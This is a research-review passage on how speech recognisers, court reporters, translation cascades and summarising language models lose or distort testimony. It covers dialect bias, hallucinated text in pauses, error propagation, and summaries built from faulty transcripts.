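The best-known evidence on race comes from a 2020 study in which Allison Koenecke and her colleagues tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* (Wolfe and Welsh, 2026) reports that the average WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. More than 20% of the Black speakers' clips produced unusable transcripts, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'. Errors became more frequent as people used more features of African American English.

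The researchers traced the gap to the acoustic models. The language models they examined had lower perplexity for African American English than for mainstream English, even though that dialect includes sentences such as "He a pastor". The main problem was therefore pronunciation rather than unfamiliar grammar.

Since then, many developers have replaced separate acoustic and language models with single networks, and WERs for mainstream American speech are now often close to zero on simple test sentences. Metzger and colleagues' results suggest that speakers with other accents have benefited less consistently. But the later studies used different recordings, so they cannot show how far the 2020 gap has narrowed.

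Conversations in patients' homes are much harder than test sentences. Zolnoori and colleagues recorded nurses visiting patients in New York and compared four recognisers with careful manual transcripts. They recruited 35 Black and white patients, but the error rates come from 860 utterances by ten of them, five in each group. One system, Wav2Vec, did so badly that the researchers dropped it from most of the analysis. These are the median WERs for the other three:

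| System | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Transcribe, general version | 33% | 50% |
| Amazon Transcribe, medical version | 37% | 54% |
| Whisper (large-v3) | 72% | 75% |

The differences were statistically significant for both Amazon systems but not for Whisper. With only five people in each group, though, one speaker who was unusually hard to transcribe could account for much of the gap. Overall error was surprisingly high, given that the researchers had chosen long recordings with little background noise. The same version of Whisper had a word error rate of 3.5% when Zolkepli tested it on LibriSpeech, a standard collection of audiobook recordings.

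The general Amazon system had an average WER of 86% on utterances of fewer than five words, compared with 37% on those of more than 11, partly because it often attributed the patient's words to the nurse. In an interview, a short answer may matter most. If the question is "Did you report it to the police?" and the software assigns the "No" to the wrong person, the claimant seems not to have answered.

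The general Amazon transcripts also contained fewer negative words than the patients had used, mainly in the Black patients' speech. A 2026 review, *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, found that clinical recognisers still make errors with negation, drug names, measurements, and left and right, any of which can make a medical note dangerous.

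### Invented text in pauses

Speech recognisers sometimes output sentences that correspond to no speech in the recording, which researchers call hallucination. This differs from misrecognising a word, such as "wines" for "vines", where someone who replays the recording may see how the mistake happened.

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often Whisper added words that speakers had not said. In spring 2023, the researchers used Whisper to transcribe 13,140 clips, averaging ten seconds, from interviews with 437 Americans. Some of these people had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers transcribed each clip twice, a few days or weeks apart, then checked by hand the cases where the two transcripts differed and contained more words than the speaker had said.

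One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript added an instruction to combine softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added one about dipping sticks in egg wash. In another clip, the speaker described a boy and an umbrella, and the transcript added a passage about a "terror knife" and several killings.

About 1.4% of the transcripts contained invented text. At that rate, a 300-sentence interview would contain about four inventions. The true rate was probably higher, because the method missed any invention that was the same both times. The researchers classed 38% of the inventions as harmful. These included violence, false names or relationships, made-up illnesses, and phrases typical of online videos, such as "Thank you for watching!"

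Pauses seem to be part of the reason transcripts contain invented text. When there is no speech to constrain it, the decoder produces text that was common in its training data. Invented text appeared in 1.7% of clips from people with aphasia and 1.2% of clips from other speakers. Silence or very weak speech made up 41% of the first group's recordings and 15% of the second's. A larger share of silence still predicted invented text after controlling for age, education and other factors.

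Koenecke and colleagues plausibly suggest that non-native speakers may also be at risk because they hesitate more, but their study did not establish this. The same statistical model included whether English was the speaker's first language, and the estimate for this variable was far too imprecise to show an effect in either direction.

Interpreted interviews contain many stretches without speech, for example while an official types or an interpreter reads their notes. They also contain speech in languages the software may not be set to transcribe. Koenecke and colleagues had set Whisper to English, but it sometimes produced text in other languages. It correctly transcribed a passage of Ukrainian in one case, but in another it produced a made-up loop of Chinese that ended with the words for "thanks for watching". Their 1.4% does not include these cases.

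OpenAI improved Whisper later that year. When the team retested the 187 clips that had produced invented text, only 12 still did. The drop was too large to be luck, since the same clips had produced invented text in 312 of 374 transcripts in the spring.

Other companies' recognisers produced no invented text on the same 187 clips, and the researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. However, they had selected the clips because Whisper failed on them, which favoured the other recognisers. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) later reported that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR also produced invented text for 25.2% of noise-only recordings, and Funasr-ASR for 29.3%.

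Whisper still invents text when it receives no speech. In Zolkepli's tests, the large-v3 version output words for 61.9% of 42 clips of quiet room noise and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other non-speech sounds. Published rates vary widely. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), Barański and colleagues found text for 40.3% of non-speech recordings, while *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports 99.97%. The studies used different recordings, and Zolkepli notes that the rate also depends on whether researchers count only words or any output, even a single full stop.

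The type of recogniser matters too. *Calm-Whisper* reports a rate of only 13.52% for a Conformer-CTC system, which has a different design. The recordings contained no speech, so all these figures show what is likely to happen if long silences reach the software, not the error rate for an interview.

*Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) describes 16 transcripts of real conversations, four of which contained invented sentences. In one, a woman was talking about her mother's death, and Whisper added "My wife, whom I loved so much". A summariser could easily report this as a second bereavement. The sentence fits the subject and tone, so a reader would probably not realise it was invented without listening to the recording.

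The usual remedy for invented text is to detect speech first and send only those parts of the audio to the recogniser. Cutting the audio into shorter pieces may also help. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) found that invented text became noticeably more frequent in files longer than 30 seconds, and that Whisper's own settings offered only limited protection against it.

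Training a recogniser to stay silent can make it delete real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose developers had added non-speech recordings to its training. It output words for only 16.7% of the quiet clips, but it recovered just 41.1% of the phrases spoken by people or synthetic voices, compared with 69.8% for the original. Zolkepli then trained Whisper on both silence and spoken examples of the phrases it tends to invent. This version output words for 2.4% of the quiet clips and recovered 82.7% of the real phrases. Buyers therefore need both figures, because a recogniser can avoid inventing words by leaving out real speech.

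### Fillers and self-corrections

Besides pausing, hesitant speakers use fillers, repeat words and correct themselves. Many transcripts leave these out to make the text easier to read. This is usually harmless, but some of the omitted words carry meaning.

A self-correction typically has three parts. In "He came on Tuesday, no, sorry, Thursday", the speaker abandons "Tuesday" (the reparandum), signals the mistake with the editing phrase "no, sorry", and then gives the repair, "Thursday". Speakers often leave out the editing phrase, and then only the rhythm or tone of voice shows that "Tuesday, Thursday" is a correction rather than a list.

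If a speaker says "Tuesday" and then corrects it to "Thursday", the cleaned-up transcript should read "He came on Thursday". If the software keeps "Tuesday" and deletes "Thursday", the transcript gives the wrong day. If it deletes only the phrase that marks the correction, a summariser may report that he came on both days. The first mistake is worse because the sentence looks normal.

Abandoned words can also contain information that the rest of the sentence needs. Suppose someone says "I gave the money to my uncle in, uh, he lived in Herat". A program that deletes everything before the new start leaves "He lived in Herat", which omits the money and no longer shows that "he" is the uncle.

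Deleting fillers can also change a transcript's meaning. Removing "um" rarely changes a fact, although it can make a speaker sound more certain. "Like" may be a filler, but in "he was like twenty" it probably means "about". "Mm-hm" and "uh-uh" can look like fillers but often mean yes and no. The 2026 review of clinical speech recognition reports that software got more than 94% of such "yes/no" cues wrong.

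Transcription software also makes mistakes with ordinary fillers and repetitions. In the home visits that Zolnoori and colleagues studied, 146 utterances contained fillers, and the general Amazon system transcribed them correctly in only 62. It inserted fillers into 77 utterances that had none, which would make those patients sound more hesitant than they were. Of the 121 utterances with repeated words, it transcribed 37 correctly, and it can create a repetition by transcribing "oh, no" as "no, no".

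Human transcription services also often leave out fillers and repetitions. Zolnoori and colleagues found that such services had a word error rate of 14% on their recordings, so they made their own transcripts. They needed the hesitations because they can be signs of cognitive impairment. A court might want them to tell whether a witness corrected a date immediately or gave two different dates.

*CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a version of Whisper that transcribes speech verbatim and records when each word occurs. The developers tested it on the clips that had caused harmful inventions in Koenecke and colleagues' study. It produced no harmful inventions, but it repeated words in a loop on ten recordings, which the developers fixed by deleting words timed at less than 50 milliseconds. For testimony, it is safer to keep a verbatim transcript and make any cleaned-up version separately, so that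 readers can check what the clean-up removed.

### Court reporters and African American English

Using a professional instead of software does not necessarily solve the problem. Court reporters in the US must transcribe with 95% or 98% accuracy to be certified, but the tests do not measure how well they handle dialects. *Testifying While Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2019) tested court reporters in Philadelphia on African American English.

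The 27 participants made up a third of the city's official court reporters. They listened to recordings of nine African American speakers from Philadelphia, New York and New Jersey. Each reporter transcribed 83 sentences that real people had used, such as "He don't eat meat". They heard every sentence twice, followed by ten seconds of silence. The reporters said the sound was better than in court and they had plenty of time. They also had to paraphrase each sentence in "classroom English", which is not part of their normal job.

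Court reporters transcribing the speech of African Americans got 82.9% of the words and 59.5% of the sentences right, according to a blog post about Jones and Kalbfeld's study, both titled *Testifying While Black*. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Study shows court reporters transcribe testimony by African Americans incorrectly* (2019) reports that errors changed the content of 31% of the 2,241 transcriptions, or roughly three quarters of the sentences with an error.

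One speaker said "he don't be in that neighborhood", and a reporter wrote "We going to be in this neighborhood". This changes the subject, the neighbourhood and the time, and drops the negation. Other transcripts were plainly wrong, such as "Wallets is the friend big" for "Mark sister friend been got married". A lawyer would notice the second error but could accept the first as accurate testimony.

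The reporters' race, education and experience made no significant difference to their accuracy. Jones and Kalbfeld found weak evidence that Black reporters understood the accents better, but those reporters also had trouble with the grammar. Some reporters assumed the recordings came from criminal cases, and many wished the speakers used "better" English.

The researchers chose the sentences for their dialect grammar and presented them without context, so the error rate in a real hearing may be lower. A court reporter would usually know what the witness was talking about and could ask for clarification, although Jones and Kalbfeld say that courts discourage this in practice. But witnesses don't repeat every sentence or wait ten seconds before the next one, which could raise the error rate. The results are still good evidence that certification does not guarantee an accurate record of dialect.

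### Correct words, wrong meaning

The court reporters found paraphrasing even harder than transcribing. Jones and Kalbfeld give the reporters' paraphrasing success rate as 33% in one passage of their paper and as the equivalent of 23% in another. Some reporters wrote down every word correctly and still misunderstood the sentence.

This can happen because African American English marks time, habit and negation in ways that mainstream English does not. Jones and Kalbfeld give the first two columns of this table, and the third shows how a reader who knows only mainstream English might go wrong:

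| Words | Meaning | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|
| "I been did my homework" | I finished it a long time ago | I have been doing it recently |
| "He be workin'" | He usually works | He is working now |
| "What had happened was" | What happened was | It happened before the events in question |
| "Don't nobody never say nothing to them" | Nobody ever says anything to them | Nobody should speak to them |

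In 2007 a judge of the Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, misread a recorded emergency call in which a woman said "he finna shoot me". "Finna" comes from "fixing to" and means "about to". The judge argued that the phrase could refer to the present or the past. But speakers of African American English can leave out "is" and not "was", so it can only mean that he is about to shoot. Jones and Kalbfeld write that this point decided the appeal. However, Simple Justice's *the courtroom of babel* (2019), a legal blog post, places the argument in a dissenting opinion, so the misreading did not decide the case.

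English learners produce other ambiguous forms, often because of how their first language works. Persian and Turkish have one pronoun for both "he" and "she", so a speaker may say "my sister" and then call her "he". A summariser could take "he" to be another person. Mandarin verbs do not change for tense, so a Mandarin speaker who says "When I arrive, the police come" may be describing a single past event rather than a regular occurrence.

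Answers to negative questions are especially easy to misinterpret. A Korean or Japanese speaker who is asked "You didn't see him?" may answer "Yes" to mean "That's right, I didn't". An English speaker would probably take this to mean that she did see him, and a language model might likewise summarize the exchange as "She saw him".

The evidence that readers misunderstand such forms comes from studies of people, and a language model may not fail on the same sentences. The 2020 finding that language models could predict African American English well is mildly reassuring, but predicting the next word well doesn't show that a model understands when an event took place. Researchers could easily adapt the court-reporter experiment by giving a model correct transcripts of dialect and learner speech, asking it to paraphrase them, and having people who speak those varieties judge the results.

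## How errors build up from one stage to the next

A date or a name reaches the summary intact only if every stage preserves it, so several fairly accurate stages can together lose a lot of information. A mistake at one stage also often affects the output of the next, which researchers call error propagation. They have studied it mainly between speech recognition and machine translation, where they can run the same translation system on a correct transcript and a faulty one and compare the results.

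### The multiplication model

Suppose software transcribes an answer, translates it and summarises it. A detail that belongs in the summary survives the three stages with probabilities p1, p2 and p3. If the stages fail independently, the chance that it survives all of them is:

P = p1 × p2 × p3

If each of three stages preserves 90% of the details, the summary preserves about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and loses or distorts the rest. Adding an interpreter who also preserves 90% lowers the figure to about 66%.

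Independence would mean that the translator does equally well whether or not the recogniser has made a mistake. In practice, a garbled word can spoil the translation of the correct words around it. Context can also reveal the right word, so that the translator repairs the error. And some details, such as unusual names, are hard at every stage. This table uses invented numbers to show how much each effect could matter:

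| Assumption | Details that survive |
|---|---|
| Each stage preserves 90%, independently | 73% |
| Garbled words nearby reduce the translator's rate to 80% | 65% |
| The translator repairs a fifth of the recogniser's errors | 75% |
| Each stage preserves 58% of names and numbers, and 98% of other details | 79% |

In the last row, names and numbers make up a fifth of the details, so each stage still preserves 90% of them on average. Overall, 79% of the details survive, which is more than in the simple model, because the failures fall on the same details and a detail can only be lost once. But only 20% of the names and numbers survive, so an official who compared them with other documents would find most of them wrong.

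In experiments, transcription errors have made language models' answers both worse and better. *VākQA* (2026) tested a language model on spoken questions in Telugu, a language of southern India. The model answered 11.9% of questions worse and 4.8% better from a speech recogniser's transcripts than from correct ones, though some of the improvements may be luck. In one question, the recogniser replaced the word for "ringworm" with a similar-sounding word, and the model's answer changed from "fungus" to "heat".

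There is also evidence that a word misrecognised in the original speech is more likely to be misrecognised in the interpretation. In *Robustness of Multi-Source MT to Transcription Errors*, Macháček, Polák and colleagues (2023) ran one recogniser on English speeches in the European Parliament and another on their interpretation into Czech. The second recogniser got 9.8% of Czech words wrong when the first had got the matching English word right, and 25.6% when the first had got it wrong. The researchers concluded from a chi-squared test (p < 0.01) that the errors were independent. But a small p-value is evidence against independence, so their counts suggest that the errors are related.

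### How a misheard word becomes a fluent sentence

In early speech translation systems, a recognition error could stop the translation from working. According to *Speech Translation and the End-to-End Promise* (2020), many of these systems relied on parsers that could not handle malformed sentences. Later systems learned from translated text and handled these errors better. Current systems usually produce a normal sentence from a faulty transcript, which helps when the error is trivial but also removes the clue that something went wrong.

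A transcript can lead to a wrong translation even when every word in it is correct. Suppose an interviewer asks in Spanish whether the soldiers left, and a man answers, "No. Dispararon" (No. They fired). If the software misses the pause and writes "No dispararon", the translation will be "They did not fire". Researchers often remove punctuation before calculating the WER, which would then be zero for this transcript.

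Similar-sounding words cause the same trouble. *PiDA* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives a Vietnamese example in which the recogniser confused "ít" (little) with "ích" (useful). A phrase that meant "break apart with little or no effect" came out in English as "break up usefully or without effect". The English is odd, but a reader without the Vietnamese could hardly guess the original.

Wrong names can also get past automatic checks. *SpeechQE* (2024) describes a Spanish recording for which Whisper's translation turned the surname "Carpanedo" into "Calpaniado" and "championship" into "camp". A program that judged the translation against an automatic transcript gave it a score of 0.93, compared with 0.61 from the metric the researchers used as their standard. The program's transcript came from a smaller version of Whisper, which had also written "Calpaniado", so the wrong name in the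 translation matched the transcript.

The following illustration, which is invented, takes one sentence through the whole chain. Most Spanish speakers pronounce "calló" (went quiet) and "cayó" (fell) identically.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Source speech | "Cuando llegaron los soldados, mi hijo se calló." (When the soldiers arrived, my son went quiet.) |
| Recognition | "Cuando llegaron los soldados, mi hijo se cayó." |
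| Translation | "When the soldiers arrived, my son fell." |
| Summary | "The claimant's son was injured in a fall when soldiers arrived." |

The recogniser got one word in eight wrong, a WER of 12.5%. The translator correctly translated "cayó" as "fell". The summariser then added an injury, which the correct word, "calló" ("went quiet"), would not have suggested. If a medical report later says that the son was never hurt, his father will appear to have exaggerated.

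If the man went on to say "He didn't speak again all night", a translator that received both sentences might have corrected "cayó" to "calló". One that worked sentence by sentence could not have used that context.

Nelson, Wotherspoon and colleagues (2024) traced real errors through the same three stages in *Cross-Lingual Conversational Speech Summarization with Large Language Models*. They used Whisper to transcribe Spanish phone calls, NLLB to translate the transcripts, and several language models to summarise the translations. In one call, the line "You eat all you earn" led to a summary that described someone as "so poor" and possibly "comatose".

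Another error in that call changed how a speaker came across. Whisper tended to output "Gracias" as a filler, and NLLB translated it as "Thank you, I'm all right". GPT-4 then wrote that the speaker kept giving this reply and that these "mundane responses" might indicate detachment. In an asylum interview, a caseworker could take such a remark as a comment on the claimant's manner.

Self-corrections can also make translations worse. In *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation*, Züfle, Teleki and colleagues (2026) took cleaned-up transcripts of English phone calls, put different kinds of hesitation back in, and translated them into eight languages. Fillers such as "um" had no measurable effect on translation quality, but false starts and self-corrections lowered it by 3 to 4 points on an automatic quality score. People who marked errors in the output of four translation systems found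 1,098 places where a system had deleted a hesitation or correction, and 446 where it had added one or changed its type.

### Word error rate and translation quality

Researchers often measure the damage with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a machine translation shares with a human one. The table compares translations of correct transcripts with translations of faulty ones:

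| Study and languages | WER | BLEU, correct transcript | BLEU, faulty transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macháček and colleagues, English to Czech, simulated errors | 10% | 33.3 | 26.3 |
| Macháček and colleagues, English to Czech, simulated errors | 30% | 33.3 | 15.8 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, Vietnamese to English, stronger recogniser | 8.6% | 33.0 | 26.3 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, Vietnamese to English, weaker recogniser | 15.3% | 33.0 | 22.4 |
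| Nelson and colleagues, Spanish to English, phone calls | 29.1% | 30.3 | 21.8 |

The Vietnamese WERs come from a different part of the collection than the BLEU scores, so those pairings are approximate.

In the Czech simulation, each 5-point increase in WER, up to a WER of 40%, reduced the remaining score by 11% to 14%. This is roughly what the multiplication model predicts. The simulation suited the model well because the researchers inserted errors into each word at random.

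Real errors are less regular than simulated ones. At a WER of about 30%, the simulated errors lowered BLEU by 17.5 points and the errors in the Spanish calls lowered it by only 8.5, so WER alone does not determine how much translation quality falls. One plausible reason for the smaller drop is that many mistakes in casual conversation affect fillers and repetitions, which matter little to the translation.

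WER is an even weaker guide to the translation quality of single sentences. *Listen, Understand and Translate* (2020) reports a correlation of −0.205 between WER and BLEU on an English–French test, so WER accounted for only about 4% of the variation in translation scores. The paper's system did not translate from a finished transcript, so the link may be stronger in a cascade, which does.

The type of error also matters. Nguyen and colleagues estimated how much each type increased the editing needed to turn the machine translation into a human one. In a ten-word sentence, one deleted or inserted word added about 13 percentage points. A wrong vowel added about 10 points, a wrong tone 8 and a wrong consonant 7. A foreign word that the recogniser had spelled out in Vietnamese syllables added only 6, although such words made up more than half of the stronger recogniser's substitutions. The measure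 counts edits regardless of their importance, and the foreign word could be the name of someone's employer or home town.

Developers can train a translation model to handle recognition errors. Nguyen and colleagues replaced some words in their training sentences with similar-sounding ones, which raised BLEU on the stronger recogniser's transcripts by 2.04 points without harming the translation of correct text. The retrained model also correctly produced "little or no effect" from the faulty Vietnamese sentence. Its BLEU score was still more than 5 points lower on automatic transcripts than on correct ones. A model trained this way might also wrongly "repair" a strange but accurate statement, and testimony can contain many of those.

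The last stage seems to hide much of the damage. In Nelson and colleagues' experiment, transcription and translation errors together lowered the summaries' scores by 10% at most. The researchers suggest that either the summarisers still found the key information or the scoring method, which counts words shared with a reference summary, missed the harm. The "comatose" example shows that the second explanation is at least partly right. Sensitivity to earlier errors also varies between models. *Student Research Abstract* (Wang, 2025) found that these errors harmed Mistral's dialogue summaries more than those of BART, an older model.

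### Translating directly from audio

A direct system turns speech in one language into text in another without first producing a transcript. Developers hoped that skipping the transcript would avoid error propagation. *Attention-Passing Models for Robust and Data-Efficient End-to-End Speech Translation* (2019) offered some early support. It found that improving or degrading the transcript affected a cascade more than the alternatives, although one supposedly more integrated design was just as sensitive to errors in its intermediate text. The newest direct systems are speech language models, which are large language models that accept audio.

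*Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025), the broadest recent comparison, tested 12 cascades, six speech language models and four older direct systems on 13 language pairs. The cascades were the most reliable overall, but the two best speech language models, Voxtral and Qwen3-Omni, often matched or beat them. Qwen3-Omni also generally did better than cascades built on a closely related language model, so part of its advantage probably comes from the audio. On a smaller set of translations, human judges gave one leading cascade an average of 81.7 out of 100, a speech language model 80.4 and an older direct system 78.3.

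Other results from the period mostly agree. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) reports that cascades did best in a 2025 evaluation of simultaneous translation. In *End-to-end Automatic Speech Recognition and Speech Translation* (2025), new direct models still trailed a cascade of Whisper and NLLB on English-to-German translation.

The phone calls that Züfle and colleagues studied are closer to testimony than prepared speech is. Cascades performed much better on these calls than systems that worked directly from the audio. On a measure of overlap with a human translation, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 61 for German when given an automatic transcript and 55 when given the audio. The study's two commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.2, are older than the leading models of late 2026, so the gap may have narrowed.

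But direct models can outperform cascades when the recogniser is weak in the speaker's language. In *NaijaS2ST* (2026), Gemini 3.1 and a specially trained direct model both beat a cascade on Nigerian languages. *Ti-Audio* (2026) also reports that a direct model for Tibetan dialects outperformed cascades. Papi and colleagues found that cascades favoured standard Mandarin over regional dialects more strongly than some speech language models did. These findings are relevant to asylum interviews because many applicants speak languages or dialects with few transcribed recordings.

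Studies of noisy speech report conflicting results. Papi and colleagues found that five of the six speech language models coped with noise at least as well as the cascades. The recognisers in the cascades often invented text, and the translating models, which could not check the audio, repeated the invented text or made it worse. In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, Jung and Choi (2026) also found that a speech language model did better than a cascade on noisy Korean questions.

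*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) found the opposite. Gemini 2.0 Flash was 2 percentage points better than the strongest cascade at judging whether a spoken film review was positive when the audio was clean, but 5.6 points worse in loud background chatter. A likely explanation is that Billa's noise tests used tasks such as this one, where a few key words may be enough for a cascade to answer correctly from a damaged transcript. Translation needs nearly every word, so Papi and colleagues' result is probably the better guide for testimony.

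Billa also questions how direct these models are. In two of them, the words of a transcript appeared in the intermediate calculations, and the models needed that information to do their tasks. One of the two, Ultravox, behaved much like a cascade built on the same language model. When both put a news story under the wrong topic, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Most of those errors followed a correct transcription, so they came from the language model rather than from speech recognition. But the two systems could also make the same recognition error. For example, both turned "mountie" into "Amante", lost the clue that a question was about Canada, and answered New York instead of Toronto. Another model, Qwen2-Audio, resembled its matching cascade much less.

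### What each design keeps and loses

A cascade discards intonation when it writes the transcript. Züfle and colleagues asked 18 people to rate the emotions in phone calls on a scale from 0 to 5. They rated anger 0.23 higher when they read a full transcript than when they heard the recording. Removing the hesitations as well raised ratings of fear by 0.21 and sadness by 0.29. The shifts are small, but they suggest that a clean text may give readers a different impression of a speaker.

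A model with access to the audio doesn't always use it well. On emotional speech, Papi and colleagues found cascades more robust than every speech language model except Qwen3-Omni. Billa's results were mixed. Gemini 2.0 Flash recognised sarcasm in television dialogue 68% of the time, compared with 60% for the strongest cascade, but the two were level on emotions and most of the open models did worse. Systems that output speech have a similar weakness. In a 2026 competition to preserve what speakers meant by their manner of speaking, the best system scored 1.2 points below humans on a five-point scale (Ward, de Korte and colleagues, 2026, *The Interspeech 2026 Challenge on Transfer of Pragmatic Intent in Speech-to-Speech Translation*).

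An ordinary cascade also throws away the recogniser's alternative readings. In *When End-to-End is Overkill*, Min, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked at the 20 highest-ranked transcripts for each English recording. The first contained 92.0% of the correct words, and all 20 together contained 95.5%. In one recording, the first transcript had "lecture" where the speaker said "ledger", but a lower-ranked transcript had the correct word. Translating the best candidate gave a BLEU score of 36.0, compared with 32.9 for the first, but a real system cannot identify the best candidate. When the researchers gave their translator five candidates at once, its score rose by only 0.1 points. The gain was larger once they lined up the matching words across the candidates.

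Direct systems can lose exact words. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives examples of errors by both kinds of system on noisy voice commands. When a user asked for rap, the speech language model output rock, while the cascade got it right. The cascade treated a question about rain on Monday as a transport query, which the speech language model interpreted correctly. In Papi and colleagues' human evaluation, the speech language model left something out 10 times and the cascade 6 times. These counts are too small to show which system omits more.

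For testimony, the transcript is a strong reason to prefer a cascade. In the example of the frightened son, someone who knows Spanish could find "cayó" in the transcript, replay the recording and realise that the father may have meant "calló". A direct system would leave only "fell". It could produce a separate Spanish transcript on request, but the translation might not be based on the same words. Access to the audio would not have helped the direct system choose between two words that sound identical, although the system might have caught the pause in "No. Dispararon".

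### A clean transcript of an interpreter

When a human interprets, the recogniser transcribes the interpreter's words. An interpreter may speak clearly, close to the microphone and in an accent the recogniser handles well, even if the witness is crying or speaks a rare dialect. The WER can therefore be very low when the interpretation is wrong.

Suppose an interpreter misunderstands the father's "se calló" and says in English, "When the soldiers arrived, my son fell." The software transcribes this perfectly. The transcript is the same as in the earlier example, but the WER is now zero instead of 12.5%, because WER counts only transcription errors and the interpreter made this mistake before transcription.

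If an interpreter preserves 90% of the details, the recogniser 99% and the summariser 95%, then under the multiplication model about 85% reach the summary (0.90 × 0.99 × 0.95). A perfect recogniser would raise that by less than one percentage point. An agency that tested only the transcription would find 99% of the details preserved and might wrongly conclude that the record was almost flawless.

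Interpreters' speech is also not always easy to transcribe. In the European Parliament recordings, the WER was about 15% for the Czech interpreters, 25% for the German ones and 14% for the original English speakers. Each language had a different recogniser, and the German and Czech ones were older designs, so the figures don't show whether interpreting itself made the speech harder to recognise. The interpreting was simultaneous, so the figures may not apply to consecutive interpreting.

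Names and numbers are a particular risk. *Lost in Interpretation* (Vogler, Stewart and Neubig, 2019) lists them among the hardest items for simultaneous interpreters, and speech recognisers also have difficulty with names. If the interpreter hesitates over a village's name and the recogniser replaces it with a more familiar one, the transcript may name a real place that nobody mentioned.

A recording that captures both the speaker and the interpreter can help avoid some of these errors. In *Lost in Interpreting*, Macháček, Žilinec and Bojar (2021) asked whether translation software should follow the original speaker or an interpreter. The later study of transcription errors combined English and German versions of the same speech. With simulated errors, translation into Czech scored 22.9 BLEU from English alone at a WER of 15%, and 21.6 from German alone at a WER of 10%. Using both raised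 the score to 24.6.

The German text in that test was a careful written translation, so a real interpreter's version would probably help less. Adding the German also lowered the score when the English contained no errors. Testimony also needs a transcript of the speaker's own words, so that a bilingual reader can compare "se calló" with "fell".

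## What summarising models do with faulty transcripts

A language model that summarises a faulty transcript may correct an error, repeat it, invent something to explain it, or write a sentence too vague to be wrong. In experiments on meetings, summaries of quite faulty transcripts often scored about as well as summaries of good ones, but most of those scores measure general quality. When researchers counted individual facts in summaries of phone calls, they found that many were missing.

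### Four responses to a damaged sentence

Suppose a man tells an interviewer in English, "They released me after my uncle paid the guard", and the software writes "played" instead of "paid". This invented example shows what a summary might then contain:

| Response | Summary |
|---|---|
| Repair | His captors released him after his uncle paid a guard. |
| Repetition | His captors released him after his uncle played the guard. |
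| Invention | His uncle posed as a guard to get him out. |
| Vagueness | He later regained his freedom with a relative's help. |

Repair gives the best result here. Repetition leaves an odd phrase, which may prompt a reader to check the recording. Invention replaces a bribe with an impersonation, so the man will seem to change his story if he mentions the bribe later. The vague sentence is faithful to the speaker, but it leaves out the bribe that explains how he got away.

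Repair and invention are hard to tell apart, because in both cases the model replaces an unlikely reading with one that makes more sense. If the uncle really had dressed up as a guard, "paid a guard" would be the mistake. A reader who sees only the summary cannot know whether the model corrected an error or introduced one.

A repeated error is also hard to notice if the wrong word makes sense. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026), an essay on dictation, gives the example of software that transcribes "hypertension" (high blood pressure) as "hypotension" (low blood pressure).

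Models sometimes add unsupported explanations even when the transcript is correct. In one phone call studied by Sung and colleagues, a speaker had stopped some swimming lessons for the summer because "I go to swim with these Muslim sisters". A small version of DeepSeek-R1, working from a human translation, wrote that this was "due to religious reasons". That is a guess about motive, and in an asylum case a claim about someone's religion could matter a great deal.

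### How many errors a summary can absorb

Shapira and colleagues tested four language models on increasingly faulty transcripts. They took written transcripts of product meetings, academic meetings and parliamentary committees, and used a synthetic voice to read them aloud. They then added echo and office noise, and transcribed the audio with a small version of Whisper. Including the original transcripts, they had seven levels of error, with WERs from zero to about 90%. For example, "employers" became "lawyers" and "a few weeks or months" became "the new songs".

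GPT-4o-mini acted as the judge. For each meeting, it compared a model's seven summaries in pairs and gave two points to the better one, or one point each for a tie. The researchers then calculated each model's noise-toleration point, which is the lowest WER at which its score is significantly lower than with correct transcripts. They did the same for questions about court cases and interviews, where the model had to give a short, exact answer:

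| Model | Noise-toleration point, summaries | Noise-toleration point, exact answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 29% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 4% |

The summaries remained good up to a WER of roughly 20%, but the two models that answered questions best gave significantly fewer exact answers at a WER of only 3% or 4%, because they had more right answers to lose. An organisation that accepts a WER of 20% because the summaries still seem good may therefore already be losing exact details.

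A noise-toleration point also marks where the harm becomes statistically detectable, so it is not a safe limit. A smaller test, with wider margins of error, would give the same model a higher point. A poor model can also have a high point. On a third task, labelling remarks as questions, statements and so on, the four models had points between 44% and 71%, but they did the task badly even with correct transcripts.

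The best model can change with the error rate. GPT-4o-mini answered questions better than Llama 3.1 when the WER was low and worse when it was high. The paper reports a similar reversal for summaries, but the judge compared each model's summaries only with the same model's summaries at other error levels. The result therefore shows that GPT-4o-mini's summaries declined more steeply, but not that the other models' summaries became better than GPT-4o-mini's.

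### Names, verbs and small words

The researchers also corrected one type of word at a time in the faulty transcripts, to find out which errors did the most harm. They measured the benefit of each correction relative to how much it lowered the WER:

Effectiveness = relative gain in score ÷ √(reduction in WER)

Correcting named entities, such as people, places and organisations, was most effective for GPT-4o-mini's summaries, with an average score of 0.50 across the noise levels. Correcting nouns in general scored 0.31, verbs 0.07 and adverbs slightly below zero. Llama 3.1's summaries gained more from corrected nouns than from corrected names, but correcting names was most effective for all four models in question answering. Developers may therefore get better summaries by improving the recognition of names than by lowering the overall WER.

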